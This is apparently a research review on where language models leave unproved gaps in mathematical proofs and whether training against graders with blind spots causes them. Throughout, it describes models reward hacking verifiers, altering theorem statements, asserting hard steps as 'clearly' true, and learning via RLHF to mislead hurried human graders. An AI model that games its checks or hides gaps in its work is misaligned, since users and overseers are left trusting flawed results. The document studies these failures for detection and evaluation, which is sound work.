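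The most precise figures on position come from *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, the benchmark on route-planning algorithms for robots. Each of its 34 tasks describes an algorithm that finds a good route but not always the best one. The model has to prove a limit on how much worse that route can be than the best (at most one and a half times as long, for example). Four models attempted the tasks in four settings: with no help, with the key lemmas from the original research paper, with the correct limit, and with both. The researchers ran each setting with both a plain prompt and a generic template for step-by-step reasoning.

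On average, the first error came 24% of the way through the proof with no help, 30% with the lemmas, 28% with the limit and 31% with both. The lemmas moved it later in six of the eight combinations of model and prompt.

A proof with several errors will probably have one near the start wherever errors tend to fall, so an early first error doesn't mean that errors cluster early. If n errors fall at random, the first comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through. With no help and the plain prompt, the failed proofs had roughly 4.3 recorded errors each, so chance alone would put the first at about 19%. The reported average was 22%. With the lemmas, the failed proofs had about as many errors each, but the first came at 29%. The lemmas therefore seem to have removed an obstacle near the start. This suggests that difficulty affects where proofs break, which all three explanations allow.

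An error's position in a proof also doesn't identify the kind of step it occurs in. The benchmark's sample proof concerns a well-known algorithm whose route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. The proof bounds one part of the route by the length of the shortest route, bounds the other part by half that length, and adds the two. An error a third of the way through could be in either bound, and we can't tell from its position which bound is harder to prove.

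Sorting the errors by type has a similar limitation, because an unsupported inference can occur in a core step or a routine one. With no help and the plain prompt, 160 of the 272 logical errors (59%) were unsupported inferences, where the model concluded B from A although A was not enough. Another 42 were oversimplifications, such as treating a route problem with special constraints as the ordinary travelling salesman problem, and 24 were missing edge cases. The seven types add up to 290, so some errors evidently had more than one label. With the lemmas, 136 of 230 logical errors were unsupported inferences, also 59%. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test on research-level problems, the people who wrote the questions found logical errors in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, while other kinds of error stayed well below 20%.

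In the path-planning study, GPT-5.2 did the first round of error analysis, and people then verified it. GPT-5.2 was also one of the four models under test. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* that leading models of the time struggled to locate the first error in students' solutions, even when given the correct solution. A person checking a model's list of errors can easily remove a false alarm but is less likely to notice an error that isn't on the list. If GPT-5.2 missed a gap near the start of a proof, the study may have recorded the position of a later one.

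*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, to judge all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent contest problems. The models usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps. We would expect this if the opening steps mostly set up the problem and the difficulty comes later. However, the annotators also failed any step that built on an earlier mistake. Many of the 780 incorrect steps failed only for that reason, so the total can't be used as a count of gaps.

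### Too much detail in the easy parts

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the observation closest to the question. The paper presents a system of AI agents that plan, write and check proofs of open research problems. While building it, the team noticed that models often identified what they needed to prove but asserted the hardest part without proof, using phrases such as "clearly, X holds". The same models gave excessive detail on routine steps and re-proved well-known lemmas.

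Their remedy makes the model identify the hard steps itself, by tagging every original step that isn't routine. The model must write out every case and bound inside the tags. A separate checking agent rejects words like "clearly" inside the tags, and flags both hard steps that the model left untagged and routine steps that it tagged to look substantial.

The team removed the tags on two probability problems, each of which needed a lower bound and a matching upper bound. Without tags, the model developed the easier lower bound and left the harder upper bound as a sketch. The full system had already proved both results, so the model could do the hard part, though this took a long search that cost about $1,000 for one problem and $200 for the other. In ten single attempts, five per problem, GPT-5.5 Pro never produced a complete proof.

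An and colleagues give no counts of how often models neglected the hard part, and two problems are too few to estimate a rate. Their observation is limited evidence, but it favours difficulty over grader approval as an explanation of where gaps fall, because an expert reader would check the upper bound most closely. This reasoning doesn't extend to the wording, since a confident "clearly" might get past a hurried reader.

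QED's developers also noticed that models sometimes altered the problem. A model might change "for every" to "for some", add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, and present the result as the original theorem. Every line of such a proof can be valid, so a grader who checks only whether each line follows from the last would miss the change. QED's checker therefore compares the proved statement with the original word by word.

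An and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. That would fit the approval view, but a model that misread the problem would write the same proof. Much the same behaviour is classed as oversimplification in the path-planning benchmark. To tell reward hacking from misreading, someone would have to test whether models alter problems more often after training with a grader that doesn't compare the statement proved with the original.

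### Gaps that nobody recorded

Like the judges' records from 2025, these studies contain only the gaps that somebody caught. The earlier example had 100 flawed proofs, with 50 gaps in a well-checked place (detection rate 80%) and 50 in a less-checked one (20%). The grader catches 40 of the gaps in the well-checked place and 10 in the less-checked one, so 80% of the recorded gaps lie in the well-checked place. Among the proofs that the grader accepts, 80% of the gaps lie in the less-checked place. Researchers who studied only the rejected proofs would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model from those who studied only the accepted ones.

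This bias could hide the pattern the approval view predicts. Suppose 65 of the 100 gaps were really in the less-checked place. The grader would record 13 of them, along with 28 of the 35 in the well-checked place. Only 32% of the recorded gaps would then be in the less-checked place, and the data would seem to refute the approval view.

Instructions to graders can also skew where gaps are recorded. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues told the model that listed suspected problems for the judges to highlight every step marked as trivial or obvious, "even if you think they are indeed trivial." By contrast, under the referee prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the model should not report skipped arithmetic or routine verifications, and should try to fill a gap itself before reporting it. The two models could therefore report gaps in quite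 different places in the same proof.

The choice of proofs also matters. The 888 annotated proofs from Kong and colleagues would be useful data, but they are hard cases, chosen because a model's repeated verdicts on them disagreed. This selection probably excluded proofs whose gaps the model never detected, since those would have received the same favourable verdict every time.

Their comparison of error types may have the same weakness, because an automatic grader decided which proofs had failed. In GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, 44% of the errors were strategic, meaning that the model misread the problem or aimed at the wrong target, and 28% were errors of reasoning. For a weaker model, the figures were 27% and 46%. When GPT-5.5 acted as a grader, 66% of the flawed proofs it wrongly accepted had errors of reasoning and only 10% had strategic errors. If the automatic grader tends to miss the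 same types of error, it will have missed more of GPT-5.5's reasoning errors than of its strategic ones. The figures would then be weaker evidence that a strong model fails mainly when it can't find the right approach.

### Estimating what two graders missed

The results of two graders who work separately can be used to estimate how many gaps both missed. Suppose one finds 40 gaps and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second grader caught 20 of the first grader's 40, which suggests the second catches about half of all gaps. If 30 is half the total, there are about 60. The two lists contain 50 different gaps, so both graders missed about 10. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

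The estimate is right only if the gaps one grader finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice some gaps are hard for everyone, which makes the estimate too low. In the example with 100 gaps, each grader would find 50, and we would expect 34 to be on both lists (32 from the well-checked place and 2 from the other), so the estimate would be 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74.

Estimating each place separately corrects this. The well-checked place gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 and the less-checked place gives 10 × 10 / 2 = 50, which are both right. But the second estimate depends on only two shared gaps. With one, it would be 100, and with three, it would be 33. A study would therefore need many more flawed proofs to reliably estimate missed gaps in the less-checked places, which matter most. If there are gaps that neither grader can detect, no calculation from their lists will reveal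 them.

A checker with different blind spots would help, and the obvious candidate is Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways Lean can miss a gap in a proof written in ordinary prose. First, if the proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, and the step to b is wrong, a strong automatic prover may prove c from a in another way and never test the faulty step. Second, the translation into Lean can change the claim, perhaps by adding an assumption or reversing an implication, so that the computer verifies the wrong statement.

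Wang and colleagues' system splits a proof into small steps and ignores formal results when a model judges the translation unfaithful. GPT-5.4 alone agreed with experts on 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, either picking the same first wrong step or agreeing that there was none. With the system's help, it agreed on 81.4%. When the faithfulness test was relaxed, agreement fell to 70.9%, slightly lower than with no formal evidence.

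Even this system relies partly on a language model's judgement. To save resources, it uses a model to pick out suspicious steps and sends Lean only those and a few that come before them. Lean may therefore never check a gap that the model overlooks. Checking randomly chosen steps would give a better estimate of how many gaps are missed.

### Proofs of false theorems

Asking models to prove false statements, as MathArena did, avoids part of the detection problem, because every proof they offer must be flawed, whether or not a grader notices. *BrokenMath* used 504 problems from 2025 contests. A model altered each problem, using the solution as a guide, to make it false but still plausible, and an IMO medallist refined or discarded the results. For instance, a 2025 USAMO problem to prove that a polynomial P has a non-real root became one to prove that all of P's roots are real.

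GPT-5 "proved" 29% of the false statements, the lowest rate among ten models. The rate depended on difficulty. On the problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% of the time when it couldn't. Most other models showed a similar difference, but one open OpenAI model had almost equal rates, at 42.4% and 43.2%.

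The study also tested selection by having two Qwen models each write four answers per problem and then judge which was best. Selecting answers this way lowered the rate of false proofs by 5.4 percentage points for one model and 8.6 for the other, so selection for approval favoured honest answers on balance. Even so, the models often picked a false proof when one of the other three answers was truthful.

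*BrokenMath* classifies whole answers and doesn't record where the false step is. For some problems, a counterexample could locate it. One counterexample to the altered USAMO problem is P(x) = (x² + 1)(x² + 4) with k = 2. Its only degree-2 divisors with real coefficients are constant multiples of x² + 1 and x² + 4, which have no x term, so P meets the conditions. Yet all four of its roots are non-real. A reader can test each line of a supposed proof on this polynomial. The first line that is false for it can't follow from the true lines before it, so the argument breaks there, however confidently the model worded the step.

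The method would miss an earlier step that is true but unproved. It also works poorly for statements that wrongly claim something exists, since no single example refutes them. The larger problem is that nobody can prove a false step, so we can't test whether the model left more gaps there than the difficulty would predict. False theorems are better suited to measuring which flaws graders miss.

### How much a lopsided count would show

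Suppose that researchers have overcome these problems and have an unbiased sample of 100 gaps. The approval view predicts that 70% of them will be in little-checked steps. Difficulty alone predicts 55%, which is more than half because steps that are hard to prove are often hard to check. The researchers find 65. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this result is under each view, is

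> (0.70 / 0.55)⁶⁵ × (0.30 / 0.45)³⁵ ≈ 4.4

The result is therefore about 4.4 times as probable under the approval view as under the other. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the approval view a probability of about 82%, and someone who had given it 20% should now give it about 52%.

That is moderate evidence, but changing a few doubtful classifications could reverse the conclusion. Each gap that moves from one column to the other changes the ratio by a factor of 1.9. With 62 gaps in little-checked steps instead of 65, the evidence would favour difficulty by 1.6 to 1.

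The prediction from difficulty matters just as much. If the correct prediction were 60% rather than 55%, the ratio for 65 gaps would be about 0.95, which is no evidence either way. No published study comes close to estimating that percentage to within five points.

The calculation also treats the 100 gaps as independent, but a model that gets stuck on a problem may leave the same gap in every attempt. If the gaps came in 25 groups of four, and the gaps in each group always fell in the same kind of step, the ratio would be only about 1.4. It also leaves out imitation of human proofs. If human authors skip the steps that readers skim, imitation may also predict a figure near 70%.

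### A study with the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus is a good place to start because its judges could highlight the sentences behind their verdicts. Highlighting was optional, so a study would have to fill in what the judges left out. The most useful part contains human verdicts on eight o4-mini proofs for each of 60 hard problems. Most of these 480 proofs are probably flawed. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't show these judges the model-written lists of suspected problems, so the lists can't have influenced the judging. This part also includes the proofs that a selecting model would have rejected, so researchers could check whether gaps cluster in all the model's proofs or only in those that survive selection.

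The study could have four stages:

1. Two annotators separately mark every gap in every proof, including the proofs that passed, and note whether the unjustified claim is true. Another mathematician settles which reports are real.
2. Mathematicians who haven't seen those marks rate the difficulty of every step. They work from corrected versions of the proofs, so that a visible blunder doesn't make a step seem harder.
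3. Other graders read correct proofs in which the researchers have planted gaps, to measure how often they catch a gap in each kind of step.
4. The researchers compare steps with the same difficulty rating and test whether gaps are more common where detection is less likely.

The ratings have to cover sound steps as well as gaps. Most steps in a long proof are routine, so most gaps could be in routine steps even if a model were far more likely to leave a gap in a core one. Suppose a collection of proofs has 90 routine steps and 10 core steps, and the model leaves gaps in 10% of the routine steps and 50% of the core steps. It then leaves 9 routine gaps and 5 core gaps.

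Human ratings may also misjudge what is hard for a model. The researchers could give o4-mini each step as a separate problem, with everything before it as given, and count how often it succeeds in ten attempts. If it proved a step nine times out of ten in isolation but regularly skipped it in full proofs, inability would be a poor explanation for the gap. If graders also missed planted gaps at such steps, that would support the view that the gaps reflect optimisation for grader approval.

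Imitation of human proofs would still be a rival explanation. To test it, the researchers could annotate contestants' flawed solutions to the same problems, where available. If people leave gaps in the same little-checked steps about as often as o4-mini does, training against a grader needn't be the cause.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. OpenAI has not published details of the graders it used to train o4-mini, if it used any for proofs, so the graders in the third stage would be stand-ins. If the training graders missed different steps than the stand-ins do, the study could find no clustering for that reason alone.

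## Whether changing the grader changes the flaws

Researchers can train a model themselves against a grader whose blind spot they know, so they don't have to guess which steps a company's graders missed. The three explanations also differ most in what they predict for this experiment, since only optimisation for approval predicts that gaps will follow the grader's blind spots. So far, researchers have done this only with tasks much simpler than proofs, though they have run experiments on proofs without controlling the blind spot.

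### A reward that checks two digits out of twelve

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a very simple blind spot. Each problem gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and then six digits to replace. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, the input 122112 becomes

> 12 21 21 12 12 21

The reward depends only on the last pair. Each prompt contains a twelve-digit hint, such as 22 21 11 22 11 21, with the right last pair and at least one error before it. A model that copies the hint gives a wrong answer but earns full reward.

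The team used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit, so it could already copy hints. At that point, the verifier accepted 69.5% of its answers to test problems, and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct. All five repeats showed the same pattern, as did runs from a second starting mixture.

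The opening digits of each hint are random, so a model that copies the hint gets about half of the ten unchecked digits wrong. The same starting model learned to answer almost every problem correctly when the team changed the feedback, so a lack of ability can't explain those errors.

It is less obvious why the model came to copy rather than answer correctly, since both received the same reward. In the earlier calculation with 100 proofs, two kinds of proof that always pass keep the same ratio to each other. That calculation assumes that rewarding one kind of output doesn't affect the others, which isn't true of a neural network. Here, the rejected examples in the preliminary training were correct answers with the last digit changed. These look almost identical to correct answers, so training that made them rarer probably made correct answers rarer too.

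The outcome can also depend on what share of accepted responses are wrong at the start. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, reward and correctness rose together when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The team then audited accepted answers to check whether they were really correct, and adjusted the training to make the errors found this way less likely. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final model's test answers were correct. When they audited only a random quarter, about 72 answers per run, the figure was still 95.2%.

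They also proved that no one can detect this problem from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. A rising score from the training grader therefore can't show whether a model is leaving more hidden gaps. Someone has to check accepted proofs in another way, which takes far more work than comparing twelve digits, and proof auditors also tend to miss certain errors.

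The experiment shows that a reward can greatly amplify a shortcut that a model has already learned. It doesn't show that errors move when the grader changes, because it had no second verifier that checked, for example, only the first pair. The audits exposed errors wherever they occurred, so the errors mostly disappeared.

### Which blind spot training finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) come closer to the test in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* because they compared several graders. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems with whole-number answers. The only reward was the verdict of a model judge that compared each response with the correct answer. Such judges sometimes accept empty or formulaic responses that contain no answer. The team collected 14 families of these responses and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them.

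They predicted that during training the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest "exposure", meaning how often the model produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. This is the product gᵢ(1 − dᵢ) in the earlier formula for the gaps that survive grading. A flaw that the model never produces has zero exposure, even if the judge would always accept it.

The untrained model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and training without any planted examples led to no exploitation. The team therefore planted the patterns at different rates in a preliminary round of training. Exploitation followed in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. In six of these runs, it was also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in only two was it the one the model produced most often.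 The team recorded predictions in advance for ten further runs and got nine right.

Even with the same starting model, the choice of judge affected whether the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. One judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, and the model learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. An earlier version of that judge accepted the same two patterns on 13% and 37% of problems, and the model learned to exploit it in one of three runs. A third judge accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and the model never learned to exploit it.

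In four of the ten extra runs, the team repeated an earlier run but added a rule to block one pattern. Each time, a different pattern emerged in training. These runs are the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a flaw moves when the grader changes.

If the same account holds for proofs, the approval view needs a more careful prediction. Suppose a model writes 256 proofs in each round of training. It leaves a core step unproved in 10% of them, and the grader misses that gap 20% of the time. It forgets a special case in 1% of them, and the grader misses that omission 90% of the time. The unproved core step then earns an undeserved reward about five times per round, and the forgotten case about twice. Training would reinforce the gap in the core step first, although the grader usually catches it.

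In four of the runs with planted patterns, the pattern that the model produced more often won at first, although the judge accepted the other one more readily. In three of those runs, the other pattern later took over. The grader's blind spots may therefore matter more as training goes on, and a short experiment could miss their effect.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. On such problems, an exploit is often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so it has a larger effect on training. This complicates the study of proofs, because we would also expect the most honest errors on hard problems.

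The patterns in this study replace the whole answer, so the judge has no argument to follow. According to Moya and colleagues, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found something more like a gap. A model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether its output gave the right labels for those examples. Models trained this way often skipped the rule and listed each example's label. The olympiad proofs that claimed a general result after checking a few cases have much the same fault.

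Graders that follow a grading scheme have blind spots too. Wang and colleagues (2026), whom Lyu and colleagues cite, planted known biases in such graders to study when exploitation begins. The same method would suit proofs, since the researchers would know in advance which flaws the grader favours.

### Exploits that nobody would mistake for a proof

Training against a weak grader can produce obvious flaws. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on grade-school word problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the format and the final answer. In others, a weak model judge was given the correct answer and scored each response for correctness from 1 to 5.

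Before training, the larger model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Training with the rule raised this to 72.9%, but training with the judge lowered it to 1.9%. The smaller model reached 52.1% with the rule and 20.7% with the judge. As the judge's scores for the smaller model rose, that model's responses filled with stray brackets and HTML tags, which evidently caused the judge to misgrade them.

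Changing the grader clearly changed the flaws here, but a human reader would spot these flaws at a glance. A study that looked only for well-placed gaps could therefore miss the effects of training for approval. The training method also affects the outcome, along with the grader's weaknesses. With the same grader, the larger model reached 67.8% under a method that avoids solutions where small changes to the model greatly change the reward.

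### Earlier experiments with human graders

In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback designed to stand in for human approval. They then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. This is good evidence that training for approval can produce errors that hurried people miss, but these figures don't show where in an answer the errors were.

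Kirchner and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model on grade-school maths to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that a smaller model rated convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that the smaller model rated convincing. During training, people who had limited time and took no part in the training got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The reward changed how easily they could find the errors.

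The study also retrained the smaller model between rounds so that it could keep up with the solutions it had to check. Similarly, Shao and colleagues later retrained DeepSeekMath-V2's grader on proofs that were hard to check.

### Revising a proof until the grader accepts it

A grader can shape a proof without being used to train the model, if the model keeps revising the proof in response to the grader's criticism. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognitive well" for a revision process that settles on a wrong proof that both the writer and the grader accept as basically correct.

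Their main example is a system by Huang and Yang in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another copy, the grader, lists its faults, and the first revises it. The system stops when the grader accepts the proof five times in a row. In one evaluation, it produced an accepted proof for 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems. A different grader, which had a reference solution, found most of those proofs completely wrong.

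Dang and colleagues suspect that revision is the cause. Each round removes faults that the grader can detect, so the final proof may have only faults that the grader can't. The earlier table of repeated checks shows the same process, with rejection instead of revision.

Their own run of the system was much less alarming. It produced accepted proofs for 15 of the 30 problems, and an independent model grader gave 14 of them full marks and the other one 0. In the proof that scored 0, the system stated that it had established two partial results but could not prove the final step.

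The team gave this proof to the system's grader 20 more times, and the grader accepted it six times. When they deleted the admission, the grader rejected the proof all 20 times. Apparently, the admission led the grader to check only the partial results. If each reading had a 30% chance of acceptance, five acceptances in a row would happen about once in 400 tries, but the full system can make a great many. The proof openly labelled the gap in its core step, yet it still passed because of a weakness in the grader.

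Dang and colleagues also compared two graders of their own. The stricter one passed 17.2% of flawed proofs in a benchmark test. The other, which saw three earlier attempts at each problem, agreed better with human scores but passed 26.9% of the flawed proofs. The stricter grader led to better final proofs when the team used it in their system. Changing the grader therefore affected the quality of the proofs, but these scores can't show whether the remaining gaps moved to different steps.

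The proposed remedy for the cognitive well is to take doubtful claims out of the proof and try to prove or disprove each one separately. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% with this stage and 34.3% without it, even with a large computing budget.

Their explanation for the improvement, that seeing the surrounding proof impairs the model's judgment, has weaker support. On 73 such claims, the model proved or disproved 30 when it saw the claim alone and 25 when it also saw earlier attempts at the problem. The team stresses that the model failed on 20 of those 30 when it also saw the attempts. But the totals imply that it succeeded on 15 other claims only when it saw the attempts, and a difference between 20 and 15 could easily be chance.

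### Choosing the best of 32 proofs

Selection between finished proofs also depends on the grader. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had each model produce its answer to a 2025 IMO problem by writing 32 proofs and comparing them in a knockout tournament, with the model itself judging every match.

Selection seems to have favoured correctness, at some cost to readability. One of the human judges looked briefly at some of the unselected proofs and found that some seemed more coherent than the winner but contained more factual errors. The same judge estimated that scores would have dropped below 10% without selection, compared with the 38% that the leader, GPT-5, achieved with it. In *BrokenMath*, selection among four answers also favoured honest ones on balance.

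The remark is weaker evidence against the idea that selection favours hidden gaps. A grader can often find a factual error by examining a single sentence, but might still miss a forgotten case or an unchecked condition. A proof could therefore win the tournament because its flaws were omissions. The remark is also one judge's impression of a small part of the material, with no counts.

### A model trained on graded proofs

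The *QED-Nano* project did train its model on graded proofs. The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, which followed a grading scheme for each problem. The model first learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on one proof benchmark from 33.3% to 44.9%, but barely changed its score on another, from 39.5% to 40.0%. Gemini 3 Pro graded both benchmarks. Since it was not the training grader, the first result suggests that the proofs really improved, though the two graders may miss some of the same errors.

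An experienced member of the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini. But the model had trained against GPT-OSS-20B. If training had moved gaps to steps that GPT-OSS-20B misses, Gemini might have caught them and agreed with the human reader. Comparing the human's marks with those of GPT-OSS-20B would be a better test. Measured relative to the average for each problem, the marks from Gemini and GPT-OSS-20B typically differed by about 1.2 points out of 7.

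The human reader did find serious flaws that automatic checking had missed. Both examples below come from a version of the system that repeatedly checks and revises its own proofs. On a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO, Gemini gave the proof 7 points and the human gave it 0. The proof was a long coordinate calculation that used one letter for two different quantities, contained a wrong formula, and skipped a major piece of algebra as "straightforward (though lengthy)".

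The other flaw was in an inequality proof that used a theorem about convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards. To apply it, the proof had to show that arctanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is convex between −1 and 1, meaning that its second derivative is never negative there. The proof mislabelled the first derivative, 1/(1 − x²), as the second. That expression is always positive between −1 and 1, but the true second derivative, 2x/(1 − x²)², is negative when x is negative, so the theorem doesn't apply.

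The human reader called this error "quite sneaky". It falls in the check of a theorem's conditions, where graders seem likely to miss a gap. But mixing up two derivatives is also an ordinary mistake. In its single attempt at the same problem without the revision system, the model used a different method and earned 6 points.

Both versions relied heavily on computation, which the team suspects current training methods encourage. Long calculations are tiring to check, so they could hide gaps. But the human reader generally found QED-Nano's proofs explicit and easy to follow, while the model the team started from often produced obvious flaws such as circular reasoning. The training removed many visible faults, but the sample can't show whether it also left more hidden ones.

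### An experiment with two graders

No experiment appears to have shown that changing the grader changes where gaps fall in real proofs. The QED-Nano team has released the training code, the data and the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so other researchers could try such an experiment.

Researchers would first choose two kinds of gap the model already leaves fairly often, at steps it can usually prove when given them separately. Skipped cases and unchecked conditions might be suitable. They would then train copies of the model on the same problems with different versions of one careful grader. One version would ignore every skipped case, and another every unchecked condition. A third would ignore neither, and a fourth would overlook the same number of faults at random. Mathematicians who didn't know which grader had trained each copy would mark every gap in a random sample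 of drafts, including rejected ones.

With invented figures, the approval view predicts a result like this for the first three graders:

| Model | Proofs that skip a case | Proofs with an unchecked condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| Trained with a grader that ignores skipped cases | 25% | 8% |
| Trained with a grader that ignores unchecked conditions | 8% | 25% |
| Trained with a grader that ignores neither | 8% | 8% |

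If gaps depended only on difficulty or on habits learned from human proofs, the two middle rows would be about the same, because the copies would share the same problems, starting ability and earlier exposure to human writing. Several repeats would be needed to rule out chance.

The first column of percentages also shows why the fully careful grader matters. If skipped cases stayed at 20% when the grader ignored them, the reward might appear to have had no effect unless the last row showed that a grader who noticed them would have reduced them to 8%.

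An experiment without further training could test selection alone. Two graders with different blind spots would each choose the best of the same 32 drafts, and mathematicians would compare the gaps in the chosen proofs. This would show whether a grader's choices determine which gaps readers see, but only the training experiment could show whether the model had learned to leave those gaps.

A training experiment could show that rewards can change where gaps fall in proofs, but even a clear result wouldn't show that they had done so in a commercial model whose developer hasn't published its graders.

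## Whether models know which steps they have not proved

Researchers can test whether a model recognises the gaps in its own proofs even when its developer hasn't published the graders. The simplest form of the honest-error explanation implies that the model doesn't recognise them. The most demanding version of the approval view, in which the model writes for a grader that it represents internally, implies that it does, because it has to recognise a gap in order to hide it.

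### What would count as knowing

Suppose a model writes that n³ − n is "clearly" divisible by 6 and gives no argument. Its private reasoning might show that it tried to prove the step and failed. It might reject the step when shown the proof in a new conversation. Researchers might also find signs of doubt in the network's internal activity that don't appear in the text. Each would be some evidence that the model knew it had not proved the step, but they don't all show the same thing.

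### Doubts in the private reasoning

The plainest evidence is an admission in Claude's private reasoning, quoted in the system card for Claude 4 (the developer's published report on the model). GasStationManager and Taucher (2025) picked out the passage in a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum. A user had asked Claude to prove a theorem and planned to check the proof in Lean. Claude reasoned that Lean would reject the proof if the theorem was false, "which I believe it is". The quoted passage ends before the final answer, so it shows that Claude doubted the theorem but not whether it hid that doubt from the user.

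Private reasoning that contains no doubts is harder to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models sometimes reach the right answer despite errors in their written steps, which suggests that some of the work happens outside the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that had to find the fastest of five runners. After the first step, an internal measurement already gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.97, but the model wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic. That measurement needs a single answer to look for, whereas in a proof the conclusion is known from the start and the question is whether the model has an argument for it.

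Models can also fit their written reasoning to a conclusion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models thousands of pairs of opposite questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said that a river in India was not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that the comparison meant little across continents. Neither argument mentions a leaning towards "no", which shows only when the two answers are compared.

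A model is not necessarily hiding anything when its final proof differs from its private record. *Danus* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that store each verified fact in a graph and then write a paper from it. The generated paper has to leave out routine detail because the full record can run to hundreds of facts. In the developers' experiments, the results and overall route were repeatedly correct, but the written reasoning went wrong where the system had compressed several facts into one. The system had a verified argument for these steps, but a reader who saw only the generated paper might have taken the gaps in the text for bluffs.

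### Shortcuts that models reject afterwards

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested recognition directly, using 215 Putnam contest problems with answers that are hard to guess. They kept only the solutions with the right answer, to reduce the chance of studying plain mistakes. A model then split each solution into steps and picked out those that led to the answer.

The thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. To count as a shortcut, a step had to make an obviously invalid deduction that helped the solution reach its answer. The solution also had to depend on the step, and the model that wrote it must not have withdrawn the step or acknowledged the fault. One of the researchers then checked every flagged solution by hand.

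One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is only n = 1. The ordinary version of Claude 3.7 found a solution for n = 1, then tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but it showed no such examination.

The missing argument is the core step. For n of 3 or more, a, b and c must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution. Repeating this would produce an endless sequence of ever smaller positive integers, which is impossible. The case n = 2 needs a similar argument with divisibility by 3.

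To test whether the models could detect these faults, Arcuschin and colleagues gave each model its own solutions in a new conversation and asked it the same kind of questions. The table uses their counts.

| Model | Right answers with a confirmed shortcut | Confirmed shortcut steps the model later rejected | Other steps it also rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 69 (18.8%) | 17 of 21 | 88 of 1,240 (7%) |
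| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 5 of 114 (4.4%) | 6 of 10 | 137 of 3,716 (4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 81 (3.7%) | 0 of 4 | 24 of 940 (3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 of 172 (1.2%) | 3 of 3 | 50 of 1,408 (4%) |
| Qwen 72B | 10 of 41 (24%) | 3 of 14 | 10 of 420 (2%) |
| QwQ | 1 of 115 (0.9%) | 0 of 1 | 17 of 485 (4%) |

(The paper gives 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ, but it seems to have divided each model's shortcuts by the other's number of right answers.)

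Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. The best support comes from the ordinary version of Claude 3.7, which rejected 81% of its confirmed shortcuts but only 7% of its other steps. The thinking version's result is partly circular because that model had picked out the shortcuts, but it rejected only six of its ten confirmed shortcuts when asked again. DeepSeek-R1 had only three confirmed shortcuts, and the weaker models mostly failed to recognise theirs.

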